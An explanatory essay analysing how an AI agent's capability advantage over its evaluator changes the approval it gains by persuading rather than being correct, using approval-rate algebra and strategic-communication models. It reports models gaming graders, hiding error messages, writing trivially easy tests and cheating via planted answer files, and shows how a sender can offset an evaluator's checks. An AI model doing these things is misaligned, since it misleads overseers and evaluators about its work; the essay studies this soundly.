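# How the Capability Gap Between an AI Agent and Its Evaluator Affects the Payoff from Persuasion

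## Agents trained for approval and the evaluators who judge them

In reinforcement learning, an AI system acts and receives a numerical score called the reward, and the training algorithm makes well-rewarded behaviour more frequent. The rules of chess determine the reward for a game, but no such rules exist for an essay or a piece of medical advice, so developers have a person, or a model standing in for people, judge how good the output is. The system being judged is the agent, the person or model judging it is the evaluator, and a favourable judgement is approval.

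An evaluator may approve an answer because it is right, or because it looks right and the evaluator cannot tell the difference. The persuasion payoff is the approval an agent gains when the evaluator accepts more of its wrong answers while its accuracy stays the same. The size of this payoff plausibly depends on the capability gap, which is the agent's advantage over the evaluator in information, skill or time. AI systems already do work that few people can check. If the gap keeps widening, agents might get a larger share of their approval through persuasion, though they might not.

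### From ratings to reward

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF, or feedback training). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the recipe that OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022. Developers start with a language model that can already answer questions. They show people pairs of answers to the same prompt and record which answer each person prefers. Then they fit a second model, the reward model, to those choices. It reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score, $r$. The usual assumption ties scores to choices like this:

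$$P(\text{rater prefers } A \text{ to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Raters split evenly between two answers with equal scores, and they choose an answer with a two-point lead about 88 per cent of the time. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until its predicted choices match the recorded ones.

In the last stage, the language model answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the algorithm shifts the language model towards whatever scored well. A penalty usually keeps the model near its starting point. Training then maximises the average score minus $\beta$ times a measure of how far the model has drifted, where developers choose $\beta$. Lambert's reason for the penalty is that the reward is at best a proxy for what developers want, and optimising a proxy too hard produces bad results.

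People rate only a sample of answers, so the reward model scores most of them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, therefore distinguish whether an answer is correct, whether a person short of time rates it correct, and what score the reward model gives it. Training directly optimises the score. If raters tend to approve assertive, flattering or long answers, the reward model learns that tendency from their choices, and training then rewards the agent for producing such answers.

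Human ratings are no longer the only source of reward. Developers also use verifiable rewards, where a program checks a mathematical answer or runs code against tests. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on reward signals from a variety of sources. But developers still use human preferences. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 lists "preference selection" among the jobs of the company's crowd workers.

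Where no program can check the work, another language model often acts as evaluator and scores each answer against a written rubric. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models such a judge's score as a sum:

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality of the answer, $B$ is the combined effect of the judge's biases, such as a preference for long answers, and $\epsilon$ is noise. If the noise is as likely to raise the score as to lower it, it averages out over many answers. Bias remains, so training can raise the score by increasing $B$ without improving $r_{\text{true}}$. This is an example of reward hacking, in which an agent gets high reward for behaviour that its designer would reject if they understood it. The same equation is a reasonable first approximation of how a human rater scores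 answers.

### Myopic agents

A myopic agent is trained to maximise reward only within the current episode, which is the stretch of activity over which training adds up reward. Episodes in standard feedback training are very short. Lambert treats one prompt and one answer as a complete episode, and the answer has no effect on which prompt comes next.

Suppose a user has tested positive for a disease that affects one person in a thousand, and asks an agent how likely they are to be ill. The test gives the right result 99 per cent of the time for sick and healthy people alike. The correct answer is about 9 per cent. The agent answers 99 per cent and explains fluently that a test with one error in a hundred leaves only one chance in a hundred of a mistake. The evaluator has never seen this kind of problem, finds the explanation convincing and approves the answer.

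Myopia rules out some ways of winning that approval. An agent trained over long horizons might learn to give scrupulous answers for a month so that the evaluator stops checking, and then exploit that trust. Myopic training does not reward this plan, because the benefit comes in later episodes. It still rewards a convincing explanation, because the evaluator's verdict comes in the same episode.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, prove a version of this for a stricter kind of myopia, in which training counts only the reward for the current step. In their method, an overseer scores each step by how useful it looks for the future, so the agent's foresight comes from the overseer. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the agent an incentive to control every current and future reward. Their method limits this incentive to the current step's reward, but that reward still includes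 the overseer's approval, so the agent gains if a human rater believes, rightly or wrongly, that the action will turn out well. They add that letting the agent argue for its action before the rater decides can make this kind of exploit more likely.

Longer episodes give an agent more room to game its evaluation. In one experiment, the agent wrote test cases and then code, which the experimenters graded using the agent's own tests. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but trivially easy to pass. The agent still counts as myopic in the per-episode sense, because it writes the tests and the code in the same episode.

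Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) gives two reasons to use the term "myopic" carefully. First, training may optimise behaviour over a different span from the one developers call an episode. In experiments by Krueger and colleagues, a simple agent chose each day between one point for itself and ten points for the next day's agent. Plain policy-gradient learners took the one point, but some agents trained with Q-learning ended up cooperating almost 90 per cent of the time, although the algorithm was meant to ignore later days. Second, "myopic" describes what training rewards, and the resulting model may still pursue goals that extend beyond the episode, because training does not penalise a long-term goal that scores equally well in the short term.

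### What the evaluator lacks

*LLM Wardens* (2026) uses the term "capability asymmetries" for cases in which an AI outperforms its evaluator. This can happen for different reasons, and *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) treats three of them as separate obstacles to good feedback: the evaluator has not seen the relevant information, lacks the skill to judge it, or has no time to look.

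The starkest cases occur when the evaluator lacks information. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which people trained a simulated robotic hand to grasp an object, judging its performance from two-dimensional images. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, so that it appeared to be grasping it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a software example in which an assistant tries to install a program, fails, and redirects the error message away from the screen. The user sees no error and rates the run above one that displayed the failure.

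Lang and colleagues also show that standard feedback training in such a case maximises $G_{\text{obs}}$, the value an evaluator would expect given only what is visible, rather than $G$, the true value of everything the agent did. How far the two differ depends partly on how the evaluator interprets missing information. A user who took a missing log as a bad sign would not reward the trick.

Evaluators can also lack skill and judge badly even when they have all the relevant information, as in the disease question, where all the numbers were available. Casper and colleagues cite work by Saunders and colleagues in which people checking machine-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. Casper and colleagues class this as a fundamental limitation of training from feedback and expect it to be most severe with systems that exceed human ability.

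They class haste as a tractable problem. Raters who earn a fee per example have a reason to rush, and their attention fades over a long session. Time limits can be severe even in careful studies. Wen and colleagues gave their evaluators three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of some 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is longer than most people can read in that time. A large volume of work adds to the time pressure. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports finding no published work on how people could keep up with the quantity of code and experiments that automated AI research produces.

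These shortages overlap but need different remedies. A rater with no time to open a log is in much the same position as one with no access to it, and Casper and colleagues call the result "effective partial observability". An extra hour is enough to help a rater who is rushed, but it may do little for one who doesn't know what base rates are.

Experimenters often vary the gap by changing model size, the number of adjustable parameters in a model, because size is easy to count and order, but it is only a rough stand-in for capability. Lambert gives the example of OLMoE, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI, whose average on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48, with no change in size, when its developers changed the later stages of training and left most of the rest alone. Size also doesn't capture gaps in information or time. If only one of two identical models has the source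 document, there is an information gap between systems of equal size. A small model that runs for an hour has a time advantage over a large one that must answer at once. And since larger models tend both to know more and to write better, a curve plotted against size cannot show which of the two moved the evaluator. Size also cannot be used to compare an agent with a human evaluator, because a person has no parameter count.

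### Persuasion, manipulation and honest explanation

Persuasion is communication that changes a listener's belief or verdict, whether or not the claim is true. Suppose the agent had answered the disease question correctly, against the evaluator's first guess, and had explained that in a group of 100,000 people, about 100 are ill, and 99 of those test positive. Of the 99,900 healthy people, 999 also test positive, so 99 of the 1,098 positive results, or 9 per cent, belong to sick people. This explanation would be persuasion because it changes the evaluator's mind. It would also be honest, because it persuades by giving the evaluator a calculation to check, and an agent could not use it to defend a wrong answer without making an error that a careful reader might catch.

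Manipulation is persuasion that works by misleading the evaluator or exploiting a weakness in its judgement. The argument for 99 per cent is manipulation because it exploits the common habit of ignoring how rare the disease is. Much communication falls between these cases. A confident tone or a tidy layout makes an answer more persuasive whether it is true or false, so how much it misleads depends on which kind of answer it accompanies. A reward based on approval doesn't reflect these differences, and both explanations earn the same reward if the evaluator approves both.

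Lang and colleagues offer a way to measure the difference. An evaluator can overestimate what the agent achieved ($G_{\text{obs}}$ above $G$) or underestimate it ($G_{\text{obs}}$ below $G$). They call it deceptive inflation when a policy raises the evaluator's average overestimate to look better. They call it overjustification when a policy reduces the underestimate but worsens real performance, as when an assistant clutters its output with verbose logs to prove that it did the work. They prove that when each state of the world produces one fixed observation, any policy that training settles on that looks best but isn't must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Informing the evaluator accurately can therefore also be wasteful, if it takes effort that the agent needed for the task.

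None of these definitions requires intent. Training reinforces whatever scores well, and an output can score well by misleading someone even if the model has no internal plan to mislead, as was presumably the case with the robotic hand. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a purely automated case in which one language model wrote solutions, another answered questions about them, and those answers set the reward. Accuracy rose at first, then collapsed while the reward kept climbing, because the first model had learned to produce wrong solutions to which the evaluator answered "Yes". It appears to have exploited the evaluator's acquiescence bias, a tendency to agree. Giving the evaluator the true answer on 1 per cent of prompts was enough to prevent the collapse.

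Wen and colleagues found that feedback training led people to accept more wrong answers. They call the model's behaviour "unintended", meaning that its developers did not intend it. This leaves open whether the model in some sense knows that its answer is false, but the payoff from persuasion is the same either way.

### Three expectations about a widening gap

The payoff from persuasion may grow with the capability gap, because a more capable agent facing the same evaluator can build better arguments for a wrong answer and avoid the errors that evaluators know to look for. Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *AI Alignment*, write that sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and deception worsen as models get larger. Casper and colleagues say the same about sycophancy, but add that the role of feedback training remains unclear. Both surveys rely on work by Perez and colleagues, so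 their findings are not independent. Sycophancy is also only one form of persuasion, and a model that flatters more does not necessarily earn more approval.

Another expectation is that the payoff from persuasion levels off as the agent becomes more capable. Once the agent's explanations get most of its wrong answers approved, extra capability can gain approval for only the few that remain. An evaluator who knows that every answer will sound convincing may also stop giving weight to how it sounds. Persuasion's share of the gains can still rise after the amount it earns levels off, if accuracy has also stopped improving.

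The remaining expectation is that an agent gains more approval by answering truthfully and correctly than by being persuasive. A more capable agent gets more questions right, so it has fewer wrong answers to defend, and its correct answers have real evidence behind them. Feedback training relies on a related premise, stated by Casper and colleagues, that good behaviour is easier to identify than to demonstrate. If that remains true, an evaluator can keep rewarding correct answers well beyond its own level of skill. The premise is weakest on the tasks that Casper and colleagues call too difficult for people to evaluate.

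The gap can also narrow when evaluators improve. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models against automated verifiers and then checked the results with a panel of three frontier models. Stronger verifiers reduced reward hacking but did not prevent it where the rubric omitted important failures. In those cases, judges preferred the trained model when they used the rubric and the model from before training when they did not.

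## How approval divides between being right and seeming right

Suppose an agent answers 100 questions and the evaluator says yes or no to each answer. Three numbers determine how much approval the agent gets: the share of its answers that are correct ($p$), the share of correct answers that the evaluator approves (the true acceptance rate, $T$), and the share of wrong answers that the evaluator approves (the false acceptance rate, $F$). The approval rate is

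$$A = pT + (1 - p)F$$

If an agent gives 100 answers and half are correct, an evaluator might approve 80 per cent of the correct ones and 40 per cent of the wrong ones. The agent then gets 40 approvals for being right and 20 for seeming right, so $A$ is 0.6.

The formula comes from statistics, where Rogan and Gladen used it in 1978 to correct for a test's errors. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, applies it to language models that grade other models. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the example of a judge that approves 90 per cent of correct answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones. That judge would still approve 30 per cent of the answers from a model that got everything wrong.

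The rest of this accounting is a simplification devised for this question, not a published model of feedback training. It leaves out several things that matter in practice.

### What each route pays

When an agent replaces a wrong answer with a correct one, the chance of approval for that answer rises from $F$ to $T$. Approval therefore rises by $T - F$, the evaluator's discrimination, per unit of accuracy. A higher false acceptance rate raises approval only on the answers that are still wrong, a share $1 - p$ of the total, so approval rises by $1 - p$ per unit of false acceptance. In the example, one more percentage point of accuracy adds 0.4 of a point to approval, and one more point of false acceptance adds 0.5.

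If the agent had no way to change $F$, only the first return would matter. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed training with a grader that makes random mistakes at fixed rates. As long as $T$ is larger than $F$, the share of wrong answers shrinks towards zero, and a noisier grader only slows this down. If the two rates are equal, the model drifts, and if $F$ is larger, wrong answers take over. They trained a small model to write Python with deliberately corrupted rewards, and the direction of learning changed where the theory predicted. So an evaluator who accepts 40 per cent of wrong answers at random slows learning but still teaches the agent to be right, provided they accept right answers more often than that.

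In practice, graders' mistakes are often not random. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of faulty automatic graders and concluded that the kind of mistake matters more than its frequency. If the agent can learn to trigger false acceptances, its accuracy can fail to improve or collapse, sometimes even when those acceptances are rare at the start. In one of the studies, a model learned to exploit its judge's tendency to approve answers with a stock opening, and 94 per cent of its outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:".

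$T$ and $F$ also depend on which agent's answers the evaluator is judging. Fiedler had the language model Mistral Large judge biology answers from two smaller models. Mistral Large's discrimination was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. An evaluator's error rates for one agent may therefore not hold for another.

### Splitting a gain in approval

Now compare an old agent with a new one, or the same agent before and after training. With 0 for old and 1 for new, the change in approval is exactly

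$$\Delta A = (p_1 - p_0)(T_0 - F_0) + p_1(T_1 - T_0) + (1 - p_1)(F_1 - F_0)$$

The first term is the agent's gain from being right more often, with the evaluator's error rates held at their old values. The second is its gain from the evaluator recognising more of its correct answers. This second gain may come from honest clarity, like the worked count of 100,000 people in the disease question, but a confident tone could also produce it. The last term is the persuasion payoff, and the persuasion share is that term divided by the whole gain.

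Suppose $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.6, $T$ from 0.8 to 0.85 and $F$ from 0.4 to 0.6. Approval goes from 0.60 to 0.75. Correctness accounts for 0.04 of the gain, better recognition of correct answers for 0.03, and persuasion for 0.08, or 53 per cent of the total.

This split is partly a matter of convention. The formula values extra correctness at the old error rates and persuasion at the new accuracy. Using the new error rates and the old accuracy instead gives the same total of 0.15, but assigns 0.10 of it, or 67 per cent, to persuasion. The version above seems better here because it counts only the wrong answers that the new agent still gives. Under either version, the share means little when the terms have opposite signs or the total gain is close to zero.

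A more serious problem is that $F$ can rise without any answer becoming more convincing. Suppose an agent gives 50 wrong answers out of 100. The evaluator approves 20 per cent of the 30 with obvious errors and 70 per cent of the 20 with subtle errors, so $F$ is 0.4. The agent then learns to avoid 20 of the obvious errors and changes nothing else. Subtle errors now account for 20 of the 30 remaining wrong answers, so $F$ rises to 0.53. Approval rises by 0.12 only because 20 more answers are correct, but the split attributes 0.04 of that rise to persuasion.

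This is probably common. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models grade one another's answers without an answer key. One grader, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68 per cent of the wrong mathematics solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17 per cent of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B, so $F$ rose from 0.32 to 0.83. The experiment involved no training against the grader. The stronger models made fewer surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, and tended to carry an early mistake through consistently. An experimenter can reduce the problem by comparing acceptance on the same questions. Wen and colleagues did this by measuring false acceptance only on questions that both versions of their model got wrong. The resulting rate does not fit the formula exactly, because it leaves out some of the wrong answers.

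Another way to measure the split is to remove the style and see how much reward remains. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on competition mathematics using only the scores of a process reward model, which grades each step of a solution. Scores rose above 0.9 out of 1 while accuracy stayed below 4 per cent. When they rephrased the solutions, 43 per cent of the gain in score disappeared. Correctness cannot explain the other 57 per cent, because so few of the answers were right, so some ways of seeming right survive a change of wording.

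### Three evaluators

To compare the most an agent could gain from being right with the most it could gain from seeming right, suppose it is right half the time. Its evaluators all approve 80 per cent of correct answers but differ in the share of wrong answers they approve.

| False acceptance rate | Approval now | Added by becoming fully correct | Added by getting every wrong answer approved | Second route divided by first |
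|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 1.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 3 |

As the evaluator gets worse at catching errors, persuasion can add less approval, because wrong answers already get most of the approval available to them. The approval gained by being correct shrinks even faster, so persuasion becomes more attractive relative to correctness. The ratio of the two gains is therefore a misleading measure of how much persuasion adds, since it rises even though the most persuasion can add falls by two thirds.

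The two columns show alternative routes and cannot be added, because an agent that became fully correct would have no wrong answers left to defend. The values are also upper limits, which an agent may not be able to reach.

The limits are $(1 - p)(T - F)$ for correctness and $(1 - p)(1 - F)$ for persuasion. The second is larger by $(1 - p)(1 - T)$, which is 0.10 in every row of the table. The ratio of the second to the first rises because the limit for correctness shrinks while the difference stays the same.

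That lead exists because the evaluator rejects a fifth of correct answers but accepts all of the perfectly persuasive agent's wrong ones, which means the agent's wrong answers look better than its right ones. If an agent can at best make wrong answers look as good as right ones, $F$ stops at $T$ and the two routes have the same limit. With automated judges, it may be possible to push $F$ above $T$. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which short strings, found by searching the judge's own likely outputs, pushed false acceptance above 90 per cent for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. They treat this as an upper bound, and more realistic strings had much less effect. It's harder to see how an agent would do this to a careful person, except by learning to present its wrong answers with more polish than its right ones.

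Persuasion's share of a gain in approval can rise even when the amount it adds barely changes. For example, three successive agents face an evaluator with $T$ fixed at 0.8. From the first agent to the second, accuracy rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and false acceptance from 0.4 to 0.5, so correctness and persuasion each add 0.04 to approval. From the second to the third, false acceptance rises by another 0.1 but accuracy rises only to 0.62, so persuasion adds 0.038 and correctness adds 0.006. Persuasion's share rises from 50 to 86 per cent because accuracy has nearly stopped improving.

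### Harder tasks

On a fixed set of tasks, a more capable agent gives fewer wrong answers, so persuasion can add less to its approval rate. With a false acceptance rate of 0.4, persuasion can add at most 0.30 at an accuracy of 0.5, but only 0.06 at an accuracy of 0.9. This effect can easily outweigh the tendency of a stronger agent's errors to be harder to catch. If accuracy rises from 0.5 to 0.9 while false acceptance rises from 0.4 to 0.7, greater accuracy adds 0.16 to the approval rate and persuasion adds only 0.03.

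But people tend to give more capable agents harder tasks. If the tasks get harder just enough to keep the agent correct 50 per cent of the time, the same rise in false acceptance adds 0.15 to the approval rate, and correctness adds nothing. Whether a widening capability gap makes persuasion more important therefore depends a lot on how much harder the tasks get.

Difficulty also affects the evaluator. Zhou and colleagues found that their graders recognised fewer correct answers on harder problems, while their ability to catch wrong ones showed no clear trend. The graders often worked out their own solution and compared it with the answer they were grading. In 39 per cent of the mistaken rejections on hard problems, the grader's own solution contained an error. So $T$ falls on harder problems, and an agent gains less from being right, as when an expert gives an unfamiliar correct answer to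 a confused evaluator. If $T$ dropped from 0.8 to 0.6 for the middle evaluator in the table, becoming fully correct would add 0.10 instead of 0.20, while the limit on persuasion would stay at 0.30.

### What each route costs

An agent's best way to win approval depends on the effort each option takes as well as the approval it brings. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) describes agents who choose between manipulation, real improvement and doing nothing by weighing how much each raises their chance of acceptance against the effort it takes. With the middle evaluator, a point of accuracy raises approval by 0.4 points and a point of false acceptance raises it by 0.5. If the point of accuracy takes twice the effort, persuasion gains two and a half times as much approval per unit of effort as accuracy does.

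Economists studied this problem long before language models. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) credits Holmström and Milgrom with proving in 1991 that agents with several tasks move effort from what is hard to measure to what is easy to measure. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018), Kleinberg and Raghavan asked when an evaluator can prevent this shift. In their example, a teacher grades a student on a test and on homework. The student can study, which helps with both, or cheat on each separately.

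Suppose a unit of studying adds 2 points to both a student's test grade and their homework grade, while a unit of cheating adds 3 points to only one of them. To match one unit of studying, the student needs two thirds of a unit of cheating on the test and two thirds on the homework, or 1.33 units in all. Cheating raises either grade alone faster, but some weighting of the two grades will still make the student spend all their effort on studying. If cheating added 5 points, the student would need only 0.8 units to match one unit of studying, and no grading scheme that rewards higher marks would induce them to study at all. Evaluators should therefore check several things that real competence improves together and that an agent would have to fake one by one.

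In feedback training, the closest equivalent to effort is how far a behaviour lies from what the model already does, since nobody decides how much effort to spend. Training can reinforce only what the model produces, and the usual penalty for drifting from the starting point is larger for more distant behaviour. Gupta and Joshi report experiments in which Egashira and colleagues planted loopholes in a grader for arithmetic problems. The damage depended on how much extra reward a loophole brought and how often the model triggered it before training. When the grader accepted anything containing the word "python", accuracy fell from 86 per cent to under 1 per cent. When a loophole worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it.

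In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) varied how hard it was to solve a task honestly and how hard it was to cheat. They gave five language models puzzles and planted ways to cheat in the accompanying files. Most models cheated more as the puzzles got harder, for instance when the word game Wordle allowed two guesses instead of six. In a separate experiment, the models cheated less as the experimenters hid the answer file more deeply. Two of the five cheated every time when the instructions gave the file's location, but never when they had to look for it.

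Other results on difficulty are less clear-cut. In *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), which ran eight coding models on 20 tasks, more of the models tended to attempt cheating on the harder tasks. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that cheating began in training at about the point where real performance stopped improving or fell, which fits the idea that models turn to cheating when they can no longer make progress honestly. But the models in that study cheated successfully less often on a harder programming benchmark, apparently because cheating was also harder there. Difficulty can therefore make it harder to seem right as well as to be right. All three experiments concern exploits in games and code, so we can only guess whether difficulty affects persuading an evaluator in the same way.

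### What the formula leaves out

The formula allows only a yes-or-no verdict, whereas most feedback training uses graded scores or comparisons between answers. The ceiling on persuasion comes partly from this restriction, since a reward model can always give a higher score to an answer that sounds better.

The formula also counts a refusal to answer as a wrong answer. This may matter little, because models seem to refuse rarely. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test of questions that people find easy, 95 per cent of 5,823 failed attempts by 18 models were wrong answers and 3 per cent were refusals. The formula would need a separate term for refusals if the agent were trained to say when it doesn't know.

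When evaluators check the same agent repeatedly, real improvement carries over from one check to the next, but a trick may not. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) compares, over a long series of tests, an agent that never games its evaluators with one that never improves, and looks for conditions where the first does better. A myopic agent would ignore the later benefits of improving, though its developers might consider them.

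The comparison also leaves out penalties. Fining the agent for every rejected answer would not change the result, because it only rescales the reward for approval. The fine has to fall on wrong answers that the evaluator approved, which requires someone to find them afterwards. Suppose a later audit catches only one in ten of these and takes away five times the reward for an approval. An approved wrong answer is then worth half the normal reward on average. With the middle evaluator, becoming fully correct would now add 0.30 and getting every wrong answer approved would add 0.15, which reverses the order of the two routes.

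Finally, the formula treats the evaluator as passive, with error rates that the agent influences. An evaluator who knows that the agent gains from approval can discount what the agent says, which would change $T$ and $F$ together.

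## What theories of strategic communication predict

Since the early 1980s, economists have studied how well listeners can protect themselves by discounting what an interested party says. In their models, a sender (here, the agent) wants a particular decision, and a receiver (the evaluator) makes it. The models differ mainly in whether the sender can lie and whether the receiver allows for it.

### A prosecutor and a rational judge

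Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, ask whether a sender can gain by persuading a receiver who is perfectly rational and knows what the sender wants. Their example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both initially believe that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses the investigation, including which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order. By law, he must then report the full result, so he cannot lie or hide anything.

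If 30 of 100 defendants are guilty and there is no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. With an investigation that settled every case, she would convict 30. The prosecutor does best with a less accurate investigation, which points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. When the judge sees this result, she knows that the chance of guilt is exactly one half, and she convicts. She therefore convicts 60 defendants, although she knows that 70 of the 100 are innocent.

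Her beliefs are nevertheless right on average. In 60 cases she puts the chance of guilt at 50 per cent, and half of those defendants are guilty. In the other 40 she is certain of innocence, and all 40 are innocent. Her average belief in guilt is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, the same as before she saw the evidence. A rational receiver's average belief always equals her starting belief, because if a type of evidence left her too confident on average, she would know and adjust. Kamenica and Gentzkow call this condition Bayes plausibility and prove that it is the only limit the receiver's rationality puts on the beliefs a sender can produce.

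So the prosecutor can't raise the judge's average belief in guilt, but he can choose how her belief varies from case to case. She would acquit at 30 per cent anyway, so he loses nothing when her belief falls to zero in 40 cases. Those falls allow it to rise just far enough for a conviction in the other 60.

The prosecutor gains because he controls what he and the judge both find out. He doesn't need secret knowledge, since they start with the same beliefs and see the same result. His eloquence makes no difference either, because the judge responds only to what the result implies about guilt.

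The prosecutor also needs the verdict to be yes or no. If the judge instead gave each defendant a score equal to the probability of guilt, the average score would be 0.3 whichever investigation the prosecutor chose. Similarly, an agent could not raise its average reward by persuasion if its evaluator scored each answer by a well-calibrated probability that the answer was correct.

### Raising the standard of proof

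Suppose the judge considers a wrongful conviction nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, and so convicts only when she is at least 90 per cent sure of guilt. At least nine in ten of the people she convicts must then be guilty, so even if she convicts all 30 guilty defendants, she can convict at most 3.3 innocent ones. The prosecutor can therefore achieve a conviction rate of at most one third, with one in 21 of the innocent convicted.

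More generally, if a share $p$ of defendants is guilty and the standard of proof $q$ is higher than $p$, the highest possible conviction rate and the matching false acceptance rate are

$$A_{\max} = \frac{p}{q}, \qquad F = \frac{p\,(1 - q)}{q\,(1 - p)}$$

and innocent people make up a share $1 - q$ of those convicted. For an AI agent, $p$ is the share of its answers that are correct. The table shows how many wrong answers in 100 an agent could get past a rational evaluator who has no other information.

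| Correct answers in 100 | Wrong answers approved, 50% standard | Wrong answers approved, 90% standard |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 3.3 |
| 60 | 40 | 6.7 |
| 90 | 10 | 10 |
| 95 | 5 | 5 |

Under the 90 per cent standard, a more accurate agent can at first get more wrong answers approved, because the evaluator will accept one wrong answer for every nine correct ones. Once the agent's accuracy reaches 90 per cent, the evaluator approves everything without hearing any argument. From then on, none of the wrong approvals are due to persuasion, and their number falls as accuracy rises further.

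A modest improvement in an evaluator's checking may achieve little against an agent that can adapt to it. Suppose the judge has a check of her own that clears a fifth of the innocent defendants who reach it and never clears a guilty one. A prosecutor who knows this can run a looser investigation that implicates 37.5 of every 70 innocent defendants. The check clears 7.5 of them, and the judge still convicts 60 people in all. The prosecutor can fully offset the check unless it clears more than four in seven of the innocent. If it clears 80 per cent, convictions fall to 44.

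Kamenica and Gentzkow make the unusual assumption that the sender can commit to an investigation and to reporting its result truthfully. They show that the sender gains at least as much in their model as in any other communication game, so a sender who could lie or stay silent would do no better against the same rational receiver. But the receiver has to know how the sender chose the evidence. A judge who mistook the prosecutor's investigation for a thorough one would convict far too confidently, and an evaluator meeting a new agent may be in the same position.

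### Credulous receivers and costly lies

The judge in this example never does worse than she would by ignoring the prosecutor. She gets 70 of 100 verdicts right, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone. Kamenica and Gentzkow remark that if persuasion systematically harms receivers in the real world, limited rationality may be the reason.

Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, model persuasion with a financial analyst who publishes a forecast to a market of investors. The analyst knows the true value $x$ of a stock but wants investors to respond, on average, as if it were worth $x + b$, where $b$ is the analyst's bias. A fraction $\alpha$ of investors believes the forecast. The others know the analyst's incentives and allow for them. The analyst faces no penalty for lying, and the stock's value has no upper limit.

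In equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing their behaviour, the analyst announces $x + b/\alpha$. Suppose the true value $x$ is 100, the bias $b$ is 5 and the credulous share of investors $\alpha$ is a quarter. The analyst announces 120. Sophisticated investors subtract 20 and believe 100, while credulous investors believe 120, so the average belief is 105, as the analyst wanted. If only one investor in twenty were credulous, the analyst would announce 200, and the average would again be 105. The analyst therefore needs only a few credulous investors to get the desired average, and the fewer there are, the more each one is misled.

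This depends on there being no upper limit, but a credulous evaluator can at most approve an answer. If a fraction $\alpha$ of evaluators approves every wrong answer and the rest approve none, the false acceptance rate is $\alpha$. So with yes-or-no verdicts, the payoff from persuasion should grow in proportion to the fraction of credulous evaluators.

Kartik and colleagues count receivers as credulous if they interpret messages by a fixed rule without working out what the sender's incentives imply. A reward model that stays fixed while an agent trains against it seems to fit this description. If it gives high scores to confident answers, it will keep doing so after the agent has learned to make every answer sound confident.

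In another version of the model, all receivers are sophisticated but lying lowers the sender's payoff, perhaps because a false report takes work to fabricate or carries a legal penalty. Announcing $m$ when the truth is $x$ lowers the payoff by $k(m - x)^2$. The sender exaggerates by an amount that approaches $b/k$ as $x$ grows, so a smaller $k$ leads to bigger exaggerations. The receiver knows this, corrects for it and works out the truth. The sender loses payoff by lying and deceives nobody, but can't gain by switching to honesty, because a receiver who expects exaggeration would infer a value below the truth.

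A more capable agent can probably fabricate a convincing case with less effort, which means a lower $k$. If the evaluator knows how much easier lying has become, the agent exaggerates more but the evaluator's beliefs stay accurate. An evaluator who still applies the discount that suited a weaker agent will correct too little. This under-correction seems to be one of the more plausible ways for a widening gap to raise the payoff from persuasion.

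### Evidence that the sender cannot forge

In other models, the sender can withhold evidence but can't fake it. Suppose an agent has run its code against ten tests and can either show the log or withhold it. If all ten tests passed, it shows the log. An evaluator who sees no log can then infer that at most nine passed, so an agent with nine passes also does better by showing its log, and then so does an agent with eight. The same reasoning applies to each lower score, so the evaluator ends up treating a missing log as if no tests had passed.

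For this to work, the evaluator must know that the log exists and that the agent would have shown a good one. Milgrom and Roberts (1985) conclude in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* that a decision-maker who understands the relevant facts and the parties' motives may not need competing sources. Listening to several parties generally can't make up for a lack of that understanding, but if their interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove the need for it.

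*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) restates the central result that the truth comes out if, whatever it is, some party wants it known and can prove it. Two advocates arguing for opposite answers satisfy this condition, because the one with the right answer always wants the evaluator to see the proof. The evaluator only has to recognise a proof when shown one.

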